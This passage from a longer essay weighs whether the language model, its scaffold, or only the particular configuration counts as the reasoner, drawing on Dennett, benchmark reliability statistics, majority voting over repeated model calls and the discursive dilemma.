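The argument that reasoning belongs to its designer also applies to GPT-5.4-mini, whose abilities come from its designers' training methods and from text that other people wrote. A person's logic likewise comes partly from teachers. If the origin of a method settled whose reasoning it was, nobody would ever reason for themselves. To exclude the builder's rules but keep the model's abilities, someone who holds that the model is the reasoner has to return to the claim about reasons, which is that the model, unlike a fixed rule, can reconsider what it learned when a new case doesn't fit.

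### Habits that move into the weights

The line between scaffold and model also moves over time. *Beyond Pipelines* (Sang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes how early agents relied on external programs for planning, tool use and memory, while newer models learn to do more of this themselves. It represents the older kind of agent as a = f(π), where a is the agent's action, f is the external program and π is the model's policy (the probability it gives to each output in each situation). In the newer kind, the agent's policy is π itself. This is an idealisation, because some program still has to run the tools. But if models have now learned to plan and to decide when to search, the view that the model is the reasoner covers more of what agents do than it did in 2022.

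The main method is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes the outputs that led to success more likely. *SkillScaffold* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this can move guidance into the model's weights. The model, Qwen3-8B, first attempted each task without help and then wrote short advice based on its attempts. If the advice seemed likely to help, the program added it to the prompt for further attempts, and the model learned from both sets of attempts. When tested without the advice, the model completed 94.8% of tasks in a text-based household game, compared with 85.6% after ordinary reinforcement learning.

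Zhong and colleagues also tracked the training tasks on which advice had helped early on. On these tasks, success without advice later rose by 17 to 65 points across four environments, though the result for one, a shopping simulator, was too uncertain to rule out no change. Some of that rise must come from practice, so the comparison with ordinary training is better evidence that the advice itself had a lasting effect.

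Other kinds of support don't always transfer so well. Tang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model*, trained a small model to repair software. When the training prompts explained why a repair strategy works, the model later averaged 38.3% on three tests without those explanations, compared with 35.3% for a model that never had them and had twice as many practice attempts. Hints that nearly gave away the answer raised success during training but left the model at 32.7%. Tang and colleagues also added custom tools and automatic feedback, and removing these after training lowered the model's score by up to 7.7 points. As training went on, the model tested its repairs less often, despite having a testing tool and reminders to use it. A second model, in charge of improving the scaffold, solved this by making the submission tool run the tests automatically.

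Even in principle, training can't move all of a scaffold's support into the model's weights. *Tool-to-Self* (2026), a study of tools for examining images, found that models absorb a tool's benefit only where the tool computes something the model could recover from the input it already has. A purchasing model could likewise learn to calculate expected costs without a calculator, but it couldn't learn through practice how Cedar performed last month.

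Habits that do move into the model may still depend on the scaffold in which the model learned them. Mu, Shen and Shu (2026), in *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness*, trained a small model on simple web tasks and then reversed the order of the fields in its description of each page. Success fell from 85.0% to 19.2%, although the information, the available actions and the right choices were unchanged. This is the semantic sensitivity that Perrier and Bennett describe, and it makes it harder to say that the model has the habit independently of the scaffold.

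The argument from training also raises a problem for the model view. If testing one's repairs counts as reasoning when the weights produce it, the parity principle raises the question of why the same testing didn't count when the scaffold ran it. The best answer is that a model can decide when a test is pointless, while a submission tool always runs it. But a habit that breaks down when two fields are swapped isn't very responsive to reasons either.

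### Pen and paper, and code that a model writes

The main objection to the model view is that the standard it applies to scaffolds seems absurd when applied to people. By that standard, someone who multiplies two large numbers on paper hasn't reasoned their way to the answer, because paper doesn't respond to reasons and most people learned long multiplication from a teacher.

Defenders can reply that the person chose the method and understands it, whereas GPT-5.4-mini neither chose nor understood the rules that Opus 4.7 wrote for it. This standard is too strict, since many people multiply correctly without being able to explain why carrying digits works. A weaker standard requires only that the person decides when to use the method and would drop it if the results looked wrong.

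An agent that writes its own short script can meet this weaker condition. Suppose the model decides that the three offers need an expected-cost calculation, writes the code, reads the result and corrects the code when Birch comes out at $4,800. The interpreter did the arithmetic, but the model chose the method and caught the error, so under the reply it can be credited with the calculation, as a person would be. In a larger case from Qian and colleagues, GPT-5.4-mini's score rose by 17 to 22 points when it built scaffolds for itself, and by the reply's standard that gain is much more plausibly its own. Scaffolds from stronger builders added 27 to 31 points in the same coding environments.

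*AutoHarness* extends the reply to programs that play games without calling a model. In its most extreme version, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote complete programs that choose every move. Across 16 one-player games, these programs earned an average reward of 0.870, compared with 0.673 for the same model playing directly and 0.844 for GPT-5.2 at a high reasoning setting, although GPT-5.2 earned the higher reward in more of the individual games.

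It is doubtful that Gemini chose these methods in the sense the reply needs. Lou and colleagues designed a search procedure that kept many versions of each program, selected one to revise, and sent the model that version's errors and scores. A program took about 89 rounds of revision on average. Someone who revises code that many times in response to error messages may end up with a program that works for reasons they don't understand, and the experiment didn't test whether the model could explain its programs. The model also isn't running when the program plays, so it couldn't notice if the rules changed mid-game. At most, the model deserves credit for writing the program, as an engineer does. By the designer argument, the program's individual moves aren't the model's reasoning at the time of play.

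The model's statelessness is a problem for this view even in the simple case of the script. A person who checks a sum remembers deciding to do it. The call that reads the script's result can identify the script as the model's own only because the scaffold has put the earlier output in its prompt, and it would accept someone else's script in the same place just as readily. Both calls use the same weights, but so does every other conversation with the model, and the weights hold no record of the choice to write this script. So if owning a method requires having chosen it and still endorsing it, the model needs the scaffold's record to qualify.

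## The view that only a model in a particular scaffold can be assessed

Suppose a company's booking agent, a language model with a flight-search tool, has to buy the cheapest ticket for an employee who is taking a suitcase. One airline lists a fare of $240 and charges $60 for the suitcase. Another charges $270 with the suitcase included. The agent buys the $240 ticket, so the company pays $300 in total, $30 more than necessary. The log shows that the search tool returned the fares without the baggage fees.

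Defenders of the system view would say that the agent chose badly, while defenders of the model view might say that the model chose sensibly given the prices it had. On the third view, "Is it rational?" has no answer until someone specifies which configuration is being assessed, on which tasks and for what purpose.

Someone who holds the system view can regard the agent as the same reasoner after an engineer replaces its search tool, just as a person who buys a better calculator is still the same person. On the third view, an assessment made with the old tool doesn't apply to the new configuration without further evidence.

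### Whatever is best predicted as a reasoner

The philosophical support for this view comes from the intentional stance, which Daniel Dennett described in *Intentional Systems* (1971). He considers three ways to predict a chess computer's moves. From the physical stance, one uses the laws of physics to work out what its circuits will do. From the design stance, one follows its program and assumes that every part does its job. From the intentional stance, one assumes that the computer has certain information and goals, and predicts that it will make the most rational move. The best chess computers were already too complicated for the first two methods, so a human opponent had to use the third.

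In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) counts any system as a believer if we can predict its behaviour reliably and in quantity by taking the intentional stance. A lectern doesn't qualify, because saying that it wants to stay where it is only lets us predict that it won't move, which we knew already. Nor does a program that counts votes, since anyone who knows its rule can predict its output without attributing beliefs to it. Dennett also holds that people are free to adopt the stance or not, but that its success or failure is an objective fact.

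Applied to agents, Dennett's intentional stance suggests treating something as one reasoner when doing so best predicts its behaviour. This extends his idea, since he was asking what counts as a believer and wasn't trying to draw boundaries inside software. But he pointed out that the best stance depends on one's role. An opponent can take the intentional stance towards a chess computer, a redesigner the design stance and a repairman the physical stance, without contradicting one another.

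Three people at the company might likewise need different units:

- A budget officer wants to forecast the agent's next purchase. She can treat the whole configuration as a buyer that wants the lowest price and believes suitcases travel free. This works even if no single component holds that belief, but only while the model, tool and prompts stay the same.
- An engineer wants to stop the overpayments. He reads the log call by call and finds that the search tool leaves out the fees, so the unit he needs is the tool.
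- A manager wants one model for twenty different products. She runs each candidate in several scaffolds and counts how often it notices that a fee is missing. If a model does so in four scaffolds out of five, one overpaid ticket is weak evidence against it.

An agent with a good model and a faulty tool can predictably overpay. A defender of the third view would say there is no further fact about whether the agent or the model is the real reasoner.

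Dennett's account also suggests when to stop describing something as a reasoner. One starts by assuming perfect rationality and revises downward as errors appear. Attributing a false belief about suitcases to the agent is a small revision. If the agent also overpays whenever the fares arrive in a different order, or the destination has a long name, there are eventually so many exceptions that its behaviour is easier to predict from its design. The same model might reach that point in one scaffold but not in another, as with the web agent that failed most tasks once researchers reversed the order of some fields.

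The third view depends on the empirical claim that what people learn from one configuration often fails to hold in another. If treating the model as the reasoner gave the best predictions for every purpose, Dennett's test would favour the model view instead.

### Reliability before validity

A second argument comes from the theory of psychological testing. A test is reliable if its results stay much the same when irrelevant conditions change, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to. A test has to be reliable to be valid. A bathroom scale that gives a different weight on every floor, for example, isn't measuring body weight alone. But reliability isn't enough, because a test based only on listed fares would give the booking agent a high score every time and never detect the overpayments.

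On this view, a score that shifts with the scaffold doesn't measure a trait of the model alone. How much this matters depends on the kind of shift. Suppose three models each buy tickets in two scaffolds, one of which adds a checklist of possible fees. The table shows how often each model bought the ticket with the lowest total cost.

| | Plain loop | Loop with checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 80% |
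| Model B | 50% | 70% |
| Model C | 50% | 90% |

The checklist adds 20 points to both A's and B's scores, so A is better than B by the same margin in either scaffold. This comparison is stable even though the scores don't measure how good either model is on its own. C gains 40 points, so it scores below A without the checklist and above A with it. This is an interaction, meaning that the scaffold's effect depends on the model. In such cases, even the question of whether A is more rational than C has no answer until someone specifies the scaffold or which scaffolds to average over.

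A generalizability coefficient measures how well a ranking generalizes beyond the conditions of the test. It is the share of the relevant variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between the things being ranked, rather than from the particular tasks and scaffolds that the testers happened to use. A value near 1 means that the ranking should hold for a new set of similar tasks and scaffolds, and a value near 0 means that it is almost useless for predicting the new ranking.

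Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, calculate the coefficient for a ranking of models as:

M / (M + T/t + S/s + R/(t × s))

M is the variance between models after averaging over tasks and scaffolds. T is the variance from some models suiting some tasks, S is the variance from some models suiting some scaffolds, and R is the remaining variance. The test uses t tasks and s scaffolds. The formula omits any benefit that a scaffold gives every model equally, because it leaves the ranking of models unchanged.

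Suppose M is 4, T is 10, S is 4 and R is 40. With 50 tasks in each of two scaffolds, the coefficient is 4 / (4 + 0.2 + 2 + 0.4), or about 0.61. Adding tasks without limit raises it only to 0.67, because the scaffold term, S / 2 = 2, remains. Using 20 tasks in each of five scaffolds, which is still 100 runs per model, gives 0.70.

Hardy and colleagues applied this method to 29,923 agent runs from nine benchmarks, covering 54 models (counting each reasoning setting as a separate model) and 13 scaffolds. The coefficients ranged from 0.935 to 0.994 for ranking configurations and from 0.148 to 0.841 for ranking the underlying models. The lowest coefficient came from a test of web browsing, where even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise it only to 0.153.

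This is good evidence that many agent benchmarks give more information about configurations than about models. Part of the gap follows from the definitions, though, because differences between scaffolds count as signal when ranking configurations. Most of the benchmarks also used only two scaffolds and none used more than three, so the figures for models are uncertain. A low coefficient doesn't show that a model has no stable traits, because M and the coefficient would both be zero if all the models were equally good in every scaffold. The benchmarks measure task success, which is only indirect evidence about rationality. For safety, *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports a coefficient of 0.251, but with only five models the plausible range is 0 to 0.879.

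A defender of the model view can answer that a scaffold may hide an ability without removing it. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, the underlying capacity, from performance, what someone does with it on a particular occasion. Van Duijn and colleagues give the example of a model that fails a test because it can't produce the required answer format, even though it assigns a high probability to the right answer. The scores in the table might likewise reflect a fixed competence that the checklist helps C to use. But the defender would still need evidence of that competence, and unless they can inspect the model's internal workings, it has to come from the model's behaviour in a range of configurations.

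### Too many configurations to test

The most practical objection is that there are too many configurations. Five optional components give 2⁵ = 32 possible scaffolds, and each further component doubles the number. With ten models, 32 scaffolds make 320 configurations. If each needed a separate assessment, many assessments would be out of date before testing ended.

The other main objection is that the view explains nothing. A list of verdicts on 320 configurations doesn't show why any of them overpays or predict how a 321st would behave. The intentional stance doesn't help. Dennett himself calls intentional theory "vacuous as psychology" because it assumes rationality without explaining it. He thinks a real explanation has to move to the design stance, as the engineer did when he found the missing fees.

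Defenders can reply that researchers who assess configurations can still use results from some to predict others. They can estimate the effect of each model, the effect of each scaffold and the interaction between them, and then combine the estimates. Suppose nobody has tested Model B with the checklist. B scores 50% in the plain loop and the checklist adds 20 points for A, so the forecast for B with the checklist is 70%, which is correct. The same method also predicts 70% for C, but C scores 90% because it has a large interaction with the checklist that nobody has measured.

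Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, tested Meta's Llama-3.1-8B with all 32 combinations of planning, tools, memory, structured reasoning and reflection, on questions that require facts from several articles. Liu then predicted each combination's score from the other 31, assuming that each component adds or subtracts a fixed amount. These predictions accounted for about 87% of the variation in scores.

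That is less impressive than it sounds, because all sixteen combinations with tools scored higher than all sixteen without them. In Liu's scores, whether the agent had tools accounts for about 86% of the variation, compared with 92% for all five components. Using the sum therefore leads to the correct decision to include tools, but it helps much less in choosing the other components. Part of the effect of tools may also come from the instructions for submitting an answer, which only the agents with tools received.

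The forecasts also didn't carry over to a larger model. Adding reflection to tools lowered the 8B model's score from 0.284 to 0.212 but raised the 70B version's from 0.369 to 0.441. The 70B result comes from a single run of 100 questions, so the size of the reversal is uncertain. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) has a similar but weaker example, in which one scaffold widened the gap between two Claude models from one task in 15 to three.

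Two studies provide better evidence that researchers can isolate a model's own contribution. Hardy and colleagues estimated each model's contribution from all nine benchmarks and used the estimates to rank models on four other benchmarks. The average rank correlation with the actual results was 0.789, compared with 0.463 for a simple average of the models' scores. Three of the four comparisons involved only six or seven models, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) separated model and scaffold effects in 112 combinations of 38 models with various scaffolds. Its estimates of model ability correlated at 0.974 with ability measured in one fixed scaffold. But the average model had run in only about three scaffolds, including the fixed one, so the two measures share some data.

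The method can also fail when some combinations of model and scaffold are missing. If A had run only in the plain loop and C only with the checklist, nobody could tell how much of C's lead came from the model and how much from the checklist. Any estimate would rest on statistical assumptions that the data couldn't support. Testing every model in every scaffold on the same tasks avoids this problem, and *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) uses this design. The design still can't measure the effect of a kind of component that no tested configuration contained.

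The reply answers both objections where interactions between model and scaffold are small, but it also weakens the claim that only configurations can be assessed. If A's contribution is nearly the same in every scaffold, there is little reason not to call it a trait of A. The view is strongest where interactions are large, but forecasts for untested configurations are poor there.

### What each view expects

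The three views are claims about what to judge, so none of them strictly implies an experimental result. But each would be more useful if the evidence came out a certain way. The three views differ on seven points.

| Disputed point | If the system is the reasoner | If the model is the reasoner | If only configurations can be assessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting over repeated calls | The system can reason better than any single call | Noise shrinks, but the model's biases remain | The benefit depends on how often these calls make the same mistakes |
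| Consistency of the whole | Consistent answers can combine into a real contradiction, which a good controller can prevent | Contradictions come from the model, or are faults in record-keeping | Consistency depends on the rule that combines the answers |
| Discussion between copies | Exchange corrects errors that one copy would keep | Copies share biases and may reinforce them | The result changes with the models and the rules of exchange |
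| Self-critique and chains of calls | Review catches errors before they spread | The reviewer misses what the writer missed | Review helps some combinations of model and task and harms others |
| Tools | A tool can remove an error from the reasoner | A tool fixes its own step, while the model still chooses and interprets badly | The benefit depends on whether this model uses this tool well |
| One model in different scaffolds | Behaviour changes a lot, because part of the reasoner has changed | Characteristic errors and the ranking of models persist | Interactions are large and rankings change |
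| Forecasting agents from tests of models | Tests of the model miss much of what the agent does | Tests of the model predict the agent's decisions well | Forecasts work only for configurations close to the tested one |

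## When voting over repeated calls removes errors and when it entrenches them

Majority voting is the simplest scaffold on which the three views differ. On the system view, voting may produce better reasoning than any single call. On the model view, it should remove random errors but leave the model's biases in place. On the third view, the result depends on how often these particular calls get the same questions wrong.

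### Condorcet's jury theorem

Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, applies to a group that votes between two answers, one of which is right. It assumes that each voter is right more than half the time and that voters err independently, so one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Under these conditions, a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows.

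Suppose each call is independently right with probability 0.6. Three calls are all right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. With 11 calls, the majority is right about 75% of the time, and with 101 calls, about 98%.

By the same arithmetic, voting lowers accuracy when each call is more likely to be wrong than right. If each call is right with probability 0.4, a majority vote over 11 calls is right about 25% of the time, and one over 101 calls about 2%.

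With more than two options, the right answer can win without more than half the votes. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) proves that a large enough vote will almost certainly find the right answer if the model is more likely to give that answer than any other. For example, if a model is right 40% of the time, a large vote will do well when the errors split evenly between two wrong answers, but badly when the model gives one particular wrong answer 45% of the time.

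This helps explain why voting looked so good at first. Wang and colleagues introduced self-consistency in 2022, and PaLM-540B's large gain from it was on school mathematics, where mistakes tend to produce many different wrong numbers while correct calculations all reach the same one.

### How an average of 60% becomes 54%

A designer who checks only a model's average accuracy can misjudge how well voting will work. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on half of a set of two-option questions and 30% of the time on the other half, for an average of 60%. A majority vote of 11 calls is then right about 54% of the time, not the 75% the designer would predict by applying the jury theorem to the average.

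| Number of votes | Easy half | Hard half | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| 3 | 97.2% | 21.6% | 59.4% |
| 11 | 99.97% | 7.8% | 53.9% |
| 101 | almost 100% | almost 0% | 50% |

Each call is a fresh random draw, so calls on the same question err independently. On a hard question, however, each call is right less than half the time, so the theorem's other condition fails. Across the whole set, average accuracy is above one half, but the errors are no longer independent because a wrong answer is a sign that the question is hard. After one wrong answer, a second call on the same question has a 62.5% chance of being wrong, compared with 40% for a call on a random question.

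Voting removes noise but makes systematic errors more frequent. On the hard questions, a model that is wrong seven times in ten on a single call is wrong more than nine times in ten after voting. When Hägele and colleagues averaged o4-mini's stated probabilities instead, the bias stayed the same. A majority vote also discards the size of the minority. If Cedar gets seven votes and Birch four, the system answers "Cedar" as firmly as if all eleven calls had agreed. A scaffold that also reports the count keeps some of the model's uncertainty.

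A small trial can also be a poor guide to how a larger vote will perform. *Are More LLM Calls All You Need?* (2024) shows that accuracy can rise with the number of calls and then fall. Suppose the model is right 70% of the time on half the questions and 45% on the other half. A single call averages 57.5%, and a majority vote over 11 calls scores about 64% because accuracy on the easier half improves quickly. Accuracy on the harder half falls more slowly, which brings the score down to about 58% at 101 calls and eventually toward 50%.

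### The effective number of independent votes

For n votes with correlated errors, the effective number of independent votes is:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here r is the correlation between two voters' errors. It is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always fail on the same questions. The formula comes from the variance of an average. If each vote has variance v, the average of n independent votes has variance v/n. If every pair of votes has correlation r, the average has variance v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n, as *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives. The effective number is the number of independent votes whose average would have this same variance.

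| Correlation r | 3 votes | 11 votes | 101 votes | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 11 | 101 | none |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.5 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

The last column shows 1/r. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) points out that adding voters cannot raise the effective number of independent votes above this limit. With a correlation of 0.4, going from 11 calls to 101 adds the equivalent of about a quarter of an independent vote.

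In the 54% example, r is the variance in the model's success rate between questions (0.09) divided by the variance of a single right-or-wrong result (0.24), which is 0.375. Eleven calls are therefore equivalent to about 2.3 independent votes. This effective number doesn't predict the fall to 54%, because two or three independent votes, each 60% accurate, would score at least 60%.

The effective number of votes can't show how accurate a majority vote will be, because it measures how precise an average is. A majority's accuracy depends on whether the model is right more than half the time on each question. Consider a second model that is right 75% of the time on four fifths of the questions and never right on the rest. It also averages 60%, its errors also have a correlation of 0.375, and its eleven calls are also worth 2.3 independent votes. Yet a majority vote over those calls is right about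 77% of the time, slightly better than eleven fully independent votes with the same 60% average.

*The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) makes the same point with agents that either all copy one answer or all answer independently. If they copy 40% of the time and each is right 60% of the time, their effective number never exceeds 2.5, but the accuracy of their vote approaches 84% as more agents are added. A low effective number is a good reason to distrust agreement, but it doesn't by itself show that voting is useless.

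A designer can find out more by calling the model twice on each of a set of questions with known answers. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (Yi Liu, 2026) shows that, when there are two options, the average accuracy and correlation calculated from these pairs limit how accurate a vote can be. With an average of 60% and a correlation of 0.375, a vote of three must be right between 56.3% and 67.5% of the time. Voting is certain to help if pairs with exactly one right answer are more than twice as common as pairs with none. Neither model above meets this condition, because 30% of their pairs have one right answer and 25% have none. The rule applies to the true proportions, so a small sample can lead to the wrong conclusion.

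### Measured gains from one model

Choi and his co-authors tried to separate the benefit of voting from that of debate. They ran five copies of a small open model on seven benchmarks. They compared a vote on the copies' first answers with the results after two, three or five rounds of debate in three formats.

| Average accuracy | Single call | Vote on first answers | Best debate format |
|---|---|---|---|
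| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.9% |

On average, voting alone raised scores more than any form of debate did, so adding debate lost part of the gain from voting. Agents that read one another's answers no longer vote independently. Debate did better on some benchmarks, including a medical test on which Qwen scored up to 81.6% with debate and 79.4% with voting.

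Voting raised Qwen's accuracy on arithmetic from 81.4% to 99%, which accounts for about half of its average gain over the seven benchmarks. On judging which reply people would prefer, its accuracy rose only from 47.7% to 48.7%. One would expect this difference if Qwen's arithmetic errors mostly vary from call to call while its preference errors mostly recur, though Choi and colleagues didn't measure this directly.

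Yi Liu tested three small models on two yes-or-no tasks, one of which was deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. Qwen2.5-7B was the most accurate on both tasks with a single call, but voting over five calls raised its accuracy by at most 0.17 percentage points on one task and 0.04 on the other. Voting helped little because Qwen's answers rarely changed between calls. In one low-temperature setting, two calls disagreed on only about 0.6% of questions, and three-vote accuracy can differ from single-call accuracy by at most half the disagreement rate.

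More randomness makes voting more useful, although it usually makes each call worse. Raising Llama's temperature from 0.2 to 2.0 on the duplicate-question task lowered both its single-call accuracy and the correlation between its calls. Voting over five calls reduced accuracy by 0.06 points at the lower temperature but increased it by 2.57 at the higher one. On the other task, Phi-4-mini at high temperature trailed Llama at low temperature by 0.86 points with one call and led by 1.04 with five votes. Ranking models by single calls can therefore pick the wrong one for a scaffold that votes, as one would expect if only configurations can be assessed.

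The amount of error that repeated calls can remove also depends on the model's size and the task's difficulty. If variance makes up 60% of a model's squared error, averaging ten answers leaves 46% of the original error, and further averaging can't reduce it below 40%. In Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters, Hägele and colleagues found that variance made up a smaller share of the error in larger models on easy questions. On the hardest questions, its share held steady or rose with model size, though that trend was noisy. So when a large model gets an easy question wrong, asking it again may well produce the same mistake.

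### Votes among different models

Different models often make the same mistakes, which limits how well polling several of them can correct for the biases of any one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured this overlap on two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On the other, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance.

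Models agreed more when they came from the same company and when they were more accurate. On the first leaderboard, sharing a company raised the agreement rate by about 2 points, while a one-standard-deviation increase in one model's accuracy raised it by more than 5. This is a problem for designers, who would naturally choose the most accurate models for a panel. Mistakes in the answer keys could explain some of the pattern, since good models would all appear to make the same error on a mislabelled question. The agreement rate also differs from r because it measures whether two models give the same wrong answer, not how often they fail together.

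*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured r, the average correlation between judges' errors. Nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. The panel scored 72.0% and the best single judge 71.8%. A simulated panel with the same error rates but independent errors scored about 94%.

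On two similar sets of questions, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points, although identifying that judge would require an answer key. Even when all nine judges agreed, as they did on 319 of the original 1,000 pairs, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time.

Pairing models from different companies lowered the correlation only slightly, from about 0.44 for pairs from the same company to 0.39, and each of the three most similar pairs combined models from different companies. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46. When Kohli used the answer key to give more accurate judges more weight, the panel's score rose by only 0.2 points.

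Some of the shared "errors" in this study may be defensible readings of an ambiguous sentence, because the answer key was the majority opinion of 100 people. But ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, since the nine judges were still worth only 2.7 votes on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed.

The same problem appears in tests of professional knowledge. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, which the paper takes as a sign that the group "knows" the answers but can't find them by voting. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because 15 random guesses on a four-option question would include the right answer 98.7% of the time.

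### Selecting an answer or overturning the majority

If one candidate answer is good and the others are poor, a scaffold could try to pick the good one instead of counting votes. In *When Agents Disagree*, Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev (2026) call the difficulty of picking correctly the selection bottleneck. They ask how good a selector has to be for a mixed team of models to beat a single strong model.

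Suppose the strong model's answers average 7 out of 10. The mixed team's answers average only 6, but the best of each set averages 9. Choosing at random scores 6 and choosing perfectly scores 9, so the selector has to recover more than a third of that gap:

(7 − 6) / (9 − 6) = 1/3

A mixed team is worth using only if the selector is good enough at choosing among the candidates. If the candidates are nearly identical, even a perfect selector brings almost no improvement.

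The experiment used 42 open-ended tasks, including coding, ethics and creative writing. The mixed team was Claude Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Three other models judged each system's output against that of a single Opus call, with a score of 0.5 meaning no difference.

| System | Win rate, original judges | Win rate, independent judges |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed team, judges select the best answer | 0.810 | 0.611 |
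| Mixed team, agents vote for the best answer | 0.496 | 0.506 |
| Three copies of Opus, judges select | 0.512 | 0.500 |
| Mixed team, a model blends the answers | 0.179 | 0.312 |

The first column overstates the benefit of selection because the same judges picked the winning answers and then scored them. The second column uses two judges that were not involved in the selection, and the mixed team's advantage over a single call is nearly two thirds smaller there. A third independent judge declared a tie in almost every comparison, and including it lowers selection's score to 0.500. The order of the systems is therefore better supported than the size of the benefit. The vote in this experiment was unusual because each agent read all three answers and voted for the best instead of giving its own.

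Replacing GPT-5.4 with the weaker Claude Haiku raised the win rate to 0.929 with the original judges and 0.726 with the independent ones. Maryanskyy and colleagues suggest that a weaker model makes the best answer easier to recognise. They hadn't planned this comparison in advance, so it needs repeating.

A more cautious approach uses majority voting but overrides the majority when the minority looks right. In *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 1,754 benchmark questions and then debated them for two rounds. The final vote split two to one on 686 questions, and the dissenter was right on 175 of them, about one in four. Majority voting scored 74.3%. A perfect rule for overriding the majority would have corrected those 175 answers and scored 84.3%.

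Most of that gap is hard to recover, because the dissenter is usually wrong. If one side must be right, a two-to-one majority starts with odds of about 3 to 1 in its favour. A Bayesian controller of the kind that Papamarkou and colleagues propose should then side with the dissenter only when the evidence is at least three times as likely if the dissenter is right as if the majority is. GPT-4o, reading the full debates, overturned majorities much too readily. It was correct in 70 cases and incorrect in 94, which lowered the overall score by 1.4 points.

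He and colleagues did better with a small statistical classifier that used 22 features of each debate, such as how often agents changed their minds and whether the dissenter introduced new arguments. It made 39 correct reversals and 9 incorrect ones, a gain of 1.7 points. Eight of the features were GPT-4o's ratings of the arguments, but the gain was still 1.4 points without them. These figures are probably too high, because the researchers chose the threshold for overturning a vote separately for each benchmark, using the same questions on which they reported the gain. A single threshold for all six benchmarks gained 1.1 points, but they also chose it after seeing the results.

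Model judges improved the output in the study of open-ended writing and worsened it in the study where GPT-4o had to find the one correct answer. The tasks may explain part of the difference, since judges of open-ended writing can reward style. The GPT-4o judge also had a stronger vote to improve on, because the majority was usually right, while the vote on open-ended writing was no better than a single call.

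### What would settle the point

A plain vote over many calls to one model returns the model's most common answer to each question, so it can't correct a bias that produces that answer, such as GPT-4's on the Kahneman–Tversky pair. It is still an open question whether combining different models, or adding a selector, can correct errors that every model in the system usually makes.

An experiment could call each of several models 100 times on every question, including questions that test framing and other decision biases, and record where each model's most common answer is wrong. The researchers would then test votes, mixed panels and selectors on new calls, scoring them against an answer key that no model helped to write. If mixed panels and selectors often succeeded where every model's usual answer was wrong, that would be good evidence for treating the system as the reasoner. If the same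 errors persisted in every combination, that would support treating the model as the reasoner. If small changes of prompt, temperature or panel determined which errors persisted, only the particular configuration would have a track record worth relying on.

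## How consistent answers can add up to an inconsistent system

Agents often have to answer several linked questions, and answers that are consistent within each call can contradict one another once a scaffold combines them. On the system view, this is a real failure of reasoning. On the model view, the fault lies with the model or with poor record-keeping, and on the third view, it lies with the rule that combines the answers.

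### Three runs and a contract

The standard example comes from law. A court should hold a defendant liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. Suppose a scaffold runs a model three times on the same case file and asks three questions in each run.

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Run 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Run 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
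| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every run applies the law correctly, but the majority answers, taken together, violate it. Legal scholars first noticed this problem in courts with several judges, and *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) calls the general version the discursive dilemma. The dilemma arises here because a different pair of runs supports each premise, and only Run 3 supports both.

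A premise-based procedure takes a vote on each premise and derives the conclusion from the results, so it finds the defendant liable. A conclusion-based procedure counts only each run's verdict, so it finds the defendant not liable. Self-consistency is conclusion-based because it counts only final answers.

The two procedures can disagree even when the members are unanimous about the conclusion. List and Pettit describe three workers deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They should buy it if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker rejects a different one of these premises, so all three oppose the purchase. But each premise has a two-to-one majority, so the premise-based procedure results in buying the device.

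Majority voting can make preferences inconsistent in the same way. If three runs rank the pump suppliers Alder–Birch–Cedar, Birch–Cedar–Alder and Cedar–Alder–Birch, majorities prefer Alder to Birch, Birch to Cedar and Cedar to Alder. Grandi (2018) proves in *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* that majority voting on yes-or-no questions is guaranteed to give consistent results only when the rules connecting the questions reduce to clauses about at most two questions each. The rule "If there was no contract, there is no liability" meets this condition, but the full definition of liability does not, because it links three questions.

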